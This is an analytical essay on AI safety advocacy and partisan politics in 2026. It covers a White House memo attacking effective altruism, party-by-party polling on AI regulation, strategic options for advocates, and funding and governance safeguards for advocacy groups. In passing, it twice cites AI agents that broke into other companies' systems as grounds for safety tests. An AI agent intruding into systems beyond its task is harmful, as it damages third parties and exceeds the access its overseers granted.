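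Vice President JD Vance took a softer line. He said that companies building a Frankenstein should stop voluntarily and not come to the government for regulation. He still rejected the advocates' remedy but conceded that the danger might be real.

The following week, a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump circulated in the White House, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. The memo says that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". It lists abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds" among the movement's concerns. It names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the network, and calls their connections "the Anthropic knot".

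The memo exaggerates Dario Amodei's role by placing him at the foundation of the movement. Toby Ord and William MacAskill started it at Oxford in 2009 with Giving What We Can, a pledge to donate a tenth of one's income. Amodei was an early associate, and the family and career ties the memo describes are real. But he was much more useful to its author than an Oxford philosopher would have been. People around Trump already saw him as the main spokesman for AI safety, his company had fallen out with the administration, and one senior official told Axios that he was "a little too weird" for the president. Fox News similarly featured Al Gore in many of its climate stories.

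Some on the right also disliked the campaign. By 9 October Trump was calling AI holdouts "the enemy". In *Trump Declares AI Holdouts “THE ENEMY” As Washington Targets Tech Critics*, an article in the conservative magazine The New American, Kyrylenko (2026) objected that technological ambitions do not override constitutional rights.

### An unelected network

The critics have a stronger case than the memo makes for them, and it holds even if everyone involved is sincere. A few very rich, unelected people decided years ago that advanced AI might end the world. One funder they supported has supplied most of the field's money, including funding for Senate fellows and for a research centre that lent an expert to the Biden White House. Many people in this network give far more weight to future generations, animals and possibly conscious software than most voters do. If they are wrong about the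 danger, the whole country loses economic growth or its lead over China.

The left has its own version of this criticism. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Critics on the right see the money as an attempt to stop AI, while Gyauch-Lewis sees it as a moral excuse for the people getting rich from AI. Both object to private wealth deciding a public question.

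The complaint about process is hard to answer. It also applies to the other side, since Sacks is a venture capitalist and investors finance Leading the Future, but two unelected networks are hardly better than one. The complaint is much weaker against the network's demands. Someone who cares only about living Americans still has good reason to want tests on AI agents that have broken into other companies' systems. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards and 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. The network's unusual values may explain why it took up the subject early, but a person can support an audit without sharing them. Those values matter more for projects such as research on whether software can suffer, which the public might well refuse to pay for.

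Most of those named responded by distancing themselves from the movement. Curi and Caputo cite a 2025 interview in which Daniela Amodei said "I don't identify with that terminology", and Dario Amodei has also said he is not a member. These statements address the question of membership, but not the claim about their family's ties to Open Philanthropy.

The movement's own organisers were more open. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism says that some of its ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret, and that global health has received much more of its money than AI. The funding comparison corrects a caricature, but spending on global health is irrelevant to a critic of AI policy. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that the movement has no leader,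 even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". The drawback is that the memo's author could choose a leader for them.

Peter Singer, the philosopher who inspired much of the effective altruism movement, defended it in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026). He cited a finding that most people familiar with the movement's tenets support it, and said its donors have sent $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives. The poll result is weak evidence of support, because people who choose to learn about a movement are more likely to sympathise with it. Singer also contrasted the movement's popularity with Trump's low approval and criticised the administration's cuts. He was entitled to do so, but a reply like this helps anyone who wants to describe AI safety as a project of the president's opponents.

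### What changed in the polls

If the campaign had turned Republicans against AI safety, their support for regulation should have fallen after mid-September. Few pollsters asked the same question before and after. The best pair of polls comes from Navigator Research, a project run by progressive pollsters. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) found in December 2025 that 60% of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) put the figure at 66% in October.

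Support rose from 59% to 61% among Republicans, from 52% to 56% among independents, and from 63% to 74% among Democrats. The gap between Democrats and Republicans grew from 4 points to 13, entirely because of the rise among Democrats. If about 400 supporters of each party answered each poll, the margin of error is roughly 7 points for a change within one party and 9 for a change in the gap. On that assumption, the rise among Democrats is probably real, the rise among Republicans could be chance, and the growth in the gap is at the edge of what chance could produce.

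Trump may still have held Republican support down. If he had said nothing, ten months of AI accidents might have raised it as much as Democratic support. But independents, who had no party leader to follow, moved almost as little as Republicans did. The larger shift among Democrats is therefore what needs explaining, and some of them may have been reacting against Trump, which would be consistent with Nicholson's experiment. The comparison also starts long before the September campaign, so it can't isolate what happened that month.

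Other pollsters asked their questions only once, or published only one set of figures by party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center ran the earliest of these polls in February and March 2026, asking whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. In mid-September, *Trump and AI*, a survey of 1,007 likely voters, asked whether they put safety or innovation first. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago.

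| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There should be more regulation | Russell and colleagues, December 2025 | 63% | 59% | 4 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Safety comes before innovation | *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September 2026 | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow, 24–28 September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
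| There should be more regulation | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |

The gap depends more on the question's wording than on the date. The widest gap in the table comes from half a year before the campaign, when Annenberg asked people to judge a government that Trump led. Most of the difference between Navigator's 4 points in December and AP-NORC's 22 in September comes from the different questions, so comparing the two would wrongly suggest a sudden split.

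Republicans also do not seem to have absorbed Trump's position. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of them approved of how he was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, and 42% were not sure. Those who were unsure could still follow him if he keeps attacking the subject. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gives no figures by party but found that 64% of all likely voters thought the government needed to regulate AI, up from 61% in March. Forlini says that opposition to AI seems to have grown since the attacks on effective altruism began, but the poll offered as evidence is a single reading, published only days after the attacks started.

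Competition with China divides the parties more clearly. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), published in May, only 13% of Trump's voters wanted the government to stay out of regulating AI. Yet those who identified as MAGA split 42% to 42% between making AI safe and developing it fast enough to beat China. Among his other voters, 54% put safety first. In September, Politico found that 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split, however, on whether to slow down and risk falling behind, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Republicans who support audits may therefore still oppose a pause.

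Neither party had won the public's trust on AI by the election. Democrats led 51% to 46% in an April Fox News poll, but Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a September New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge. A week later, Rasmussen gave Democrats a significant edge. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that even among each party's supporters, only about half thought their own party was better equipped.

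### What politicians did with the issue

Not all Republican officeholders followed Trump. In 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn turned against a ten-year ban on state AI laws that fellow Republican Ted Cruz had tried to add to the president's main budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida promoted an AI bill of rights, which failed. In September 2026, just before the break with Trump, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. In the House, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte sponsored the FRONTIER Act.

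Candidates in close races had another reason to disagree with the president. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, said "we must slow down development of AI", and Senator Susan Collins of Maine wanted to balance its promise with its risks. Both lost in November, as Republicans did nearly everywhere.

Conservative organisations also kept working with safety groups. The Institute for Family Studies signed the September letter to Senate leaders, and the Heritage Foundation had been on the guest list for the New Orleans meeting. Attending a meeting commits an organisation to very little, but signing the letter was a real political risk for a conservative group, because the letter asked for binding standards and was sent two days after the president called the danger a hoax.

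Democrats used the issue more as the year went on, and Obama urged them to. But Hashim and colleagues noted in September that the party was still putting affordability first. Republicans competed for the same worried voters. A political committee funded by Trump attacked a Democrat in Colorado for supporting data centres, even as Trump was denouncing a conspiracy against them.

Democrats' willingness to delay legislation is more troubling for advocates. Politico reported in May that many Democrats preferred to wait until after the midterms before advancing AI legislation, in case they regained power. They also thought the federal proposals were weaker than existing state laws, which is a respectable reason to reject them. But a party can always expect a better deal after the next election, and the danger grows every few months in the meantime. How safety groups respond to the next such delay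 will be better evidence than any poll of whether the party has captured their cause.

### Which signs are present

| Sign | State of the evidence in late 2026 | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| A gap between the parties' voters | The gap on more regulation widened from 4 to 13 points, but most Republicans still want more | Partly |
| A gap between their votes on bills | Congress has passed no frontier safety law; the 2025 vote on state laws was nearly unanimous, and both parties have supplied sponsors | Not so far |
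| Staff and donors from one side | Effective altruists lean heavily left, and the largest donor long avoided some conservative groups | Yes |
| Demands unrelated to AI | None in the September letter or in the Future of Life Institute's demands that month | No |

The Senate's 99 to 1 vote to keep state AI laws makes the parties look more united than they are. Senators often join the winning side once the result is clear, and this was an easier vote than one to license AI companies or set binding standards would be.

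The evidence on staff comes mainly from a 2024 survey cited by Forlini, in which about 70% of effective altruists placed themselves on the left. Respondents had an average age of 32 and were highly educated, and young people and highly educated people lean left anyway. The survey covers the wider movement, including people who work on malaria and farm animals, so the share among AI safety advocates may differ. Among donors, Good Ventures began to grow less reluctant to fund conservative groups only in late 2025.

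AI safety advocacy was therefore vulnerable to partisan capture at the end of 2026, but no party had captured it. The president's allies were trying to make it look captured. The memo links the movement to abortion and veganism, though the movement's letter to the Senate mentions neither. A voter who hears only the memo can't tell that its author, not the movement, made the link.

### What Nature lost by endorsing Biden

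The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. To study what happens when an expert institution takes a side, Floyd Zhang surveyed more than 4,000 Americans in the summer of 2021 for *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023). Zhang randomly assigned participants to read about either the endorsement or the journal's new visual design.

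Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less. When Zhang offered participants articles about Covid-19, they were also much less likely to ask for the journal's articles on vaccines. Their trust in American scientists in general fell too, though by less. Biden supporters trusted the journal slightly more, but the increase was mostly not statistically significant. The endorsement had little effect on anyone's opinion of the two candidates.

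The finding applies best to organisations and people whose value lies in their reputation for neutrality, such as METR, Epoch AI and Geoffrey Hinton. In October, Navigator asked respondents to choose up to three entities they most trusted to regulate AI, and 48% picked independent experts, compared with 33% for a new federal agency. If METR endorsed a presidential candidate, it would probably lose some of that trust. Other experts might too, since the loss of trust in Zhang's experiment spread to scientists who had endorsed nobody.

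Zhang's study applies much less to Bernie Sanders or Public First, whose politics are already obvious. It also provides little evidence about milder conduct, such as a researcher posting an opinion about housing, which is not a presidential endorsement and which few voters will see. Zhang's participants read the news about *Nature* in isolation, when the pandemic had already divided the parties. The study can't show whether an endorsement would do less harm at first on AI, where Republicans and Democrats still mostly agree, or more harm by creating a division that isn't there yet.

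### The dispute over strategy

Advocates who want to avoid partisan capture disagree about how to do it. Some want the movement to drop every cause except AI. They accept that asking governments to license companies is political, but see no reason for the people asking to comment on immigration or the Middle East as well. Each unrelated opinion drives off some listeners and suggests that the speaker doesn't see AI as much of an emergency. This is good advice for neutral experts, who give up very little by following it, and Zhang's results support it.

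Discipline has limits as a defence, though. Climate campaigners talked about children and polar bears, which have broad appeal, but the subject still polarised because opponents had an interest in dividing the public. The White House memo did not depend on any careless post by Dario Amodei. A strict rule would also make coalitions harder. A trade union that lends its name to a safety bill may want help with a bill on wages, and a partner that never returns favours soon loses allies. Safety groups can probably help with laws about AI at work without adopting the union's whole programme, but they will have to judge where the boundary lies.

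A second school thinks public attention is the problem. Bills the public hasn't heard of often pass Congress with votes from both parties, because legislators gain nothing by fighting them. On this view, advocates should keep AI out of the news and work on technical measures with a few members from each party. The approach was plausible in 2024, but AI has since become a more prominent issue. The share of Navigator's respondents who put AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% by October 2026, about the same as for crime. Advocates didn't cause most of that increase and can't reverse it.

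Working quietly also favors groups that already have lobbyists, and the AI industry has more of them than safety advocates do. Without public attention, a legislator can weaken a bill without angering voters. And the critics' complaint about an unelected network would be stronger if the network began to prefer that voters not pay attention. The approach may still work for small measures that no company much wants to fight, such as money for a government testing laboratory, but it won't get a licensing law past a president who has called the danger a hoax.

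Others want to court the right. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses, so a law he opposes would need many Republican votes. Polls offer some encouragement. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports strong backing in political battlegrounds for a federal AI agency and a government safety test. Conservatives also have their own reasons to worry about AI, including its effects on work, family life and religion. Advocates can discuss these concerns honestly without pretending to share every conservative belief.

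Going further and telling conservatives that AI companies are full of liberals who want to destroy the family would give Democrats a reason to defend the companies, even if it might win applause at a conservative conference. It is also unfair to many of the people it describes. Courting the right can also change what advocates demand. "Beat China" appeals to Republicans and fits well with export controls, but it is a bad slogan for anyone who wants American companies to slow down. Trump voters outside the MAGA movement are better prospects. When Politico asked them to weigh safety against competition with China, most chose safety over speed. Effective altruists may be the wrong people to approach them now, through little fault of their own.

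The remaining option is an alliance with one party, which in practice means the Democrats. They will control Congress from January 2027, and many on the left already distrust large technology companies. Supporters of an alliance think that safety advocates who avoided the left for the sake of balance lost their natural allies, and that some went to work for the labs instead of opposing them. Waiting for support from both parties can also mean that no law ever passes. Democrats passed their 2022 climate law alone, and it is not clear that Republicans would have voted for even a weaker one.

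That law is also the best argument against copying them, because a later Congress cut it back and safety standards could not pass through the same budget procedure. Without it, Democrats would need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. To avoid both problems in 2029, they would have to win the presidency and either win a very large Senate majority or change the Senate's rules. Anyone who expects dangerous AI before then would be giving up on legislation during the years that matter most.

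The allies may not agree about AI either. Many people on the left dislike it because they think it is a fraud or a bubble, and a coalition they led would probably put more effort into campaigning on data centres, fake content and copyright than on controlling very capable systems. Those may be good causes, but a safety group that dropped its own demand for them would have been captured. It would have little bargaining power to resist, because Democrats would know that it had no other party to turn to.

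Different organisations can follow different strategies, and to some extent they already do. An institute that tests models can stay out of elections while a political committee supports candidates in both parties and a religious group talks to conservatives. The risk is that outsiders will see them as one group. Trump's adviser presented all of them as a single network using only a few shared donors, a marriage and some old job titles.

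## Ways to limit control by a few people

Advocacy groups can depend less on any single donor, party or famous person, though they can't stop opponents from describing them as one network. The easiest safeguards to adopt mostly don't change who provides the money.

### A ceiling on one funder's share

A group can limit the share of its budget that it takes from any one donor. It would then lose less if that donor did not renew a grant, so it has less reason to be cautious before a renewal. Coefficient Giving describes its grantees' wish to keep any one source below half of their budgets as an implicit match, since each dollar from another funder lets a group accept about a dollar more from Good Ventures.

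A ceiling on one donor's share limits the budget of a group that can't raise enough money elsewhere. A group that raises $1.5 million from other sources and sets a 40% ceiling can accept only $1 million from its main donor, for a total budget of $2.5 million. Coefficient will probably supply more than half of all AI safety funding in 2026, so groups could not all keep its share below half without money from outside the field.

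The ceiling also fails if a group counts institutions instead of people. Moskovitz's money can arrive through both Good Ventures and Lightcone Commons and look like two sources. The group should add up its income by original donor and treat donors who follow the same adviser as partly one donor.

Critics of this approach say that more donors can mean a vaguer message. If a conservative foundation, a trade union and a technology investor all fund a group, its safest demand is one that none of them opposes, such as "responsible AI". But a group with five equal donors risks only a fifth of its budget by annoying one, so it can make a precise demand more easily than a group whose only donor dislikes that demand. Coefficient argues that right-of-centre groups benefit from identifiably right-of-centre funders, and European groups from European ones. On that reasoning, variety matters more across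 the field than within each group, and individual groups can keep a precise message.

### Multi-year unrestricted grants

Funders can use grant conditions to redesign a group's programme, as the Garland Fund did with the NAACP's. An unrestricted grant has no such conditions. If it also lasts several years, the group has time to replace the donor before the money runs out.

In five years, the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott gave more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organisations, with no conditions and no deadline for spending it. *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau et al., 2025) surveyed 813 recipients and compared recipients' tax filings with those of similar non-profits. The median gift was $5 million, and the median ratio of a gift to the recipient's budget for the previous year was 77%. Fortune (2025) reported that the feared consequences of a "funding cliff" after recipients spent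 the money had not appeared, "at least not yet". The Center for Effective Philanthropy, which ran the *Breaking the Mold* study, says such gifts can strengthen a group's finances and reduce burnout among its leaders.

This is good evidence that non-profits can handle large gifts, but not that the gifts make them more independent, because the study's questions were about finances and results, not disagreements with donors. Only 43% of the invited organisations answered the survey, and the researchers couldn't check whether organisations that had trouble with their gift were less likely to reply. The center had also received $10 million from Scott, although other donors paid for the study. The claim about independence is therefore based mostly on reasoning, supported by the case of the Future of Life Institute, whose largest donor could not change its course.

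A multi-year unrestricted grant puts most of the risk on the donor, which can't easily stop paying a group that performs badly. A donor can also call a grant unrestricted but renew it one year at a time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund labels its grants "general support", but in its 2026 guidance it tells past recipients to apply again and warns that earlier funding doesn't guarantee more. Recipients can spend the money as they like but may still worry about the next round.

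### Several independent recommenders

A rich donor usually sets a general direction and leaves the details to a foundation's staff. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* contrasts this with a system in which several recommenders each say what they would do with any given budget, then compete to convince the donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund developed this system, the S-process, for Tallinn's giving. It has five main steps:

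1. The applicant normally has to win a "speculation grant", an advance approved by someone whom Tallinn or a fund adviser has chosen.
2. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant they evaluate, showing how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. The recommenders then discuss their differences and revise the curves.
3. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money follows each one's advice.
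4. Software takes turns on the recommenders' behalf, each time giving money to the applicant that the recommender values most at that point.
5. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

When recommenders each have their own budget, an applicant doesn't need support from a majority of them. Suppose two recommenders have $300,000 each, and one thinks a campaign for a pause is the best use of money while the other thinks it is worthless. The campaign can still get a large grant from the first, whereas a committee that needed agreement would give it nothing. In the nuclear field, by contrast, the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that the consortium chose 12 projects from nearly 500 applications. When funders decide jointly, one rejection can rule out several sources of money at once.

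According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the process recommended $1.6 million for MIRI. Six recommenders on the fund's Main Track accounted for $46,000 of this. Almost all the rest came from three recommenders on its Freedom Track, which looks for ways to avoid concentrations of authority. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, sat on the Main Track, so a conflict of interest may explain part of the difference.

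About $1.4 million of MIRI's award was a matching pledge, which it could collect only by raising money from other donors. Such pledges made up 28% of the round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also publishes recommendations that Tallinn did not fund so that other donors can support them, as in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025).

Tallinn still has most of the power. The fund had planned $2 million to $4 million for each of its two specialised tracks in 2025, but the Freedom Track's recommenders directed $14 million and the Fairness Track's $1.8 million. The split depended partly on how much Tallinn chose to defer to each recommender. *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), written by a recommender, credits the process with keeping grants responsive to the funder's views. The same critic reports that the fund has tried eligibility rules meant to limit its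 support for "advocacy" projects, and recommenders can't easily get funding for an applicant the rules exclude. The S-process therefore protects well against control by a foundation's staff but only weakly against control by the donor.

The recommenders are also less independent of each other than one might expect from their number. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names six of that year's twelve recommenders, three of whom served again in 2025. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) announced a version of the process for several funders and named seven evaluators for its first round, including Soares and Yudkowsky, both of MIRI.

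Lightcone Commons does more to spread power among donors. If a donor with $10 million and another with $5 million both want a group to get $150,000, they pay $100,000 and $50,000 respectively. If only one of them wants to fund the group, that donor pays the whole amount, and the other can't veto it. But about $15 million of the roughly $24 million that Habryka listed for the first round was to come from Tallinn and Moskovitz. Evaluators and the platform together charge 5% on top of the grants.

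The older process takes more time. The critical recommender says that the fund asked for 30 hours' work but required much more, and that applicants wait five months after the deadline for a decision. The fund's operator replied that speculation grants are meant to provide money sooner, and that they had distributed more than $8 million in two months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, is more favourable after four rounds as a recommender, but agrees that the process was breaking down under more than 200 applications.

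### Dues and small donations

Members' dues can replace part of a large donor's money, and members who elect the board can also remove a founder. Trade unions work this way. An AI safety group would need 10,000 members paying $50 each to raise $500,000, and would have to spend some of it recruiting them. Dues therefore suit groups that already ask the public to act, such as PauseAI, better than groups that draft technical standards.

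Small donors can steer a group too. If frightening emails raise the most money, the group has a reason to send more of them. Many charities call their donors "members" without giving them a vote, which brings in money but leaves the same people in charge.

### Disclosure of donors and their holdings

Publishing donors' names lets journalists and legislators look for their influence, though it doesn't reduce that influence. In AI safety, readers also need to know whether a donor owns part of a lab. A useful disclosure would give each donor's name, the share of the group's budget they provide, and their approximate holdings in AI companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation already names some supporters voluntarily. A donor can still evade disclosure by giving through a 501(c)(4) or a new company.

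Disclosure can also expose donors to retaliation. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that the NAACP could refuse Alabama's demand for its membership lists, because members had lost jobs and faced threats after earlier disclosures. Donors to AI safety had some reason for concern in 2026, when a memo attacking named people in the field circulated in the White House.

A group could protect ordinary members by naming only donors who supply more than 5% of its budget. That would still expose a wealthy donor whose company depends on federal contracts. An outside auditor could instead confirm that such a donor was within the group's donation limit and had no undisclosed shares in AI companies, although the public would have to trust the auditor.

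### Boards with members from both parties

A board with members from both parties is harder for one party to capture, because members from the other party have a reason to object when it asks for a favour. Public First applies the same idea to its leadership by pairing Carson with Stewart, one from each party. A group can get around this safeguard by choosing a Republican or Democrat whose own party no longer trusts them.

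Political balance can also lead a group to weaken a true claim. Suppose a group wants to publish a report on AI agents that broke into other companies' systems, in a week when the president calls the danger a hoax. Some board members may ask for softer wording because the facts now sound partisan, even though the evidence is strong. The group can reduce this risk by letting the board decide on alliances and strategy while technical reviewers decide on factual claims.

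Limits on control can also cause deadlock. The Federal Election Commission has six members, no more than three from one party, and needs four votes to act, so commissioners can block enforcement by splitting along party lines. An advocacy board could avoid this by having an odd number of members, including some independents.

### Written rules on election activity

An advocacy group can write its election rules before a campaign begins, so that it doesn't have to make them up while a donor or candidate is pressing for help. The rules can cover questions the law leaves open, such as whether a charity's chief executive may personally endorse a candidate. If the group has a 501(c)(4) arm, the rules can limit its support to candidates of either party who meet a published test, such as how they voted on three named bills.

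A strict rule against supporting candidates looks wise for neutral experts, since an experiment found that *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden lowered Trump supporters' trust in the journal. But openly political groups would lose the chance to help legislators who took risks for them. Donations can also get around such a rule, because a gift reserved for education, like Anthropic's to Public First Action, can free other money for campaigns.

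### A spokesperson who is not the chief executive

A famous spokesperson can't change a group's demands in a television interview if the chief executive sets policy and the spokesperson only explains it. The group could give the spokesperson a fixed-term contract and no seat on the board, which would make parting as easy as it was for the Center for AI Safety with John Sherman. A succession plan would name who takes over if the spokesperson leaves, and those people should already be giving some interviews.

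This arrangement may not attract a former senator, who might reasonably refuse to defend positions he has no part in choosing. Viewers may still take him for the leader. If he brought in the main donor, the chief executive will hesitate to overrule him. The argument for separation rests on reasoning and a few cases like Sherman's.

### A worked example

A hypothetical group has a budget of $5 million. One donor provides $3.5 million of it, or 70%, and decides each December whether to renew. A former Democratic senator runs the group and gives nearly all its interviews.

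As in the earlier calculation, suppose a controversial demand would raise the chance of losing the main donor by 10 percentage points. Suppose also that a three-year grant would give the group time to replace half of any money it lost. The budget is $5 million throughout the table.

| Change | Expected loss from the demand | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $350,000 | – |
| 10,000 members paying $50 each | $300,000 | Staff and money for recruitment |
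| A 40% ceiling | $200,000 | Finding $1.5 million from other donors |
| A three-year unrestricted grant | $175,000 | The donor gives up yearly control |
| The ceiling and the three-year grant | $100,000 | Both of the above |

If the demand is worth $250,000 to the cause, the group would stay quiet in the first two cases and speak in the others. The ceiling helps less if the new donors follow the main donor. If there were a 50% chance that the donors of the new $1.5 million would leave with the main donor, the expected loss under the ceiling alone would be $275,000, and the group would stay quiet.

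Disclosure, a two-party board and an election rule would not change these figures, though they might prevent other problems. A third worthwhile change would be for the group to appoint someone other than the senator as chief executive and divide interviews equally among the senator, a Republican former official and a scientist. If the senator left in disgrace, the group would lose the person who gives a third of its interviews, rather than nearly all of them. But it would probably get less coverage, and the senator might lose interest in a smaller role.

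The group should start with the three-year grant, because it has to persuade only one donor, who already likes its work. It could then use the three years to find the other $1.5 million. The protection fades as the grant runs down, so the group should negotiate the renewal at least a year before the grant ends. If it never finds the money, a 40% ceiling would halve its budget, and it would do better to stay at 70% and keep asking for long grants.
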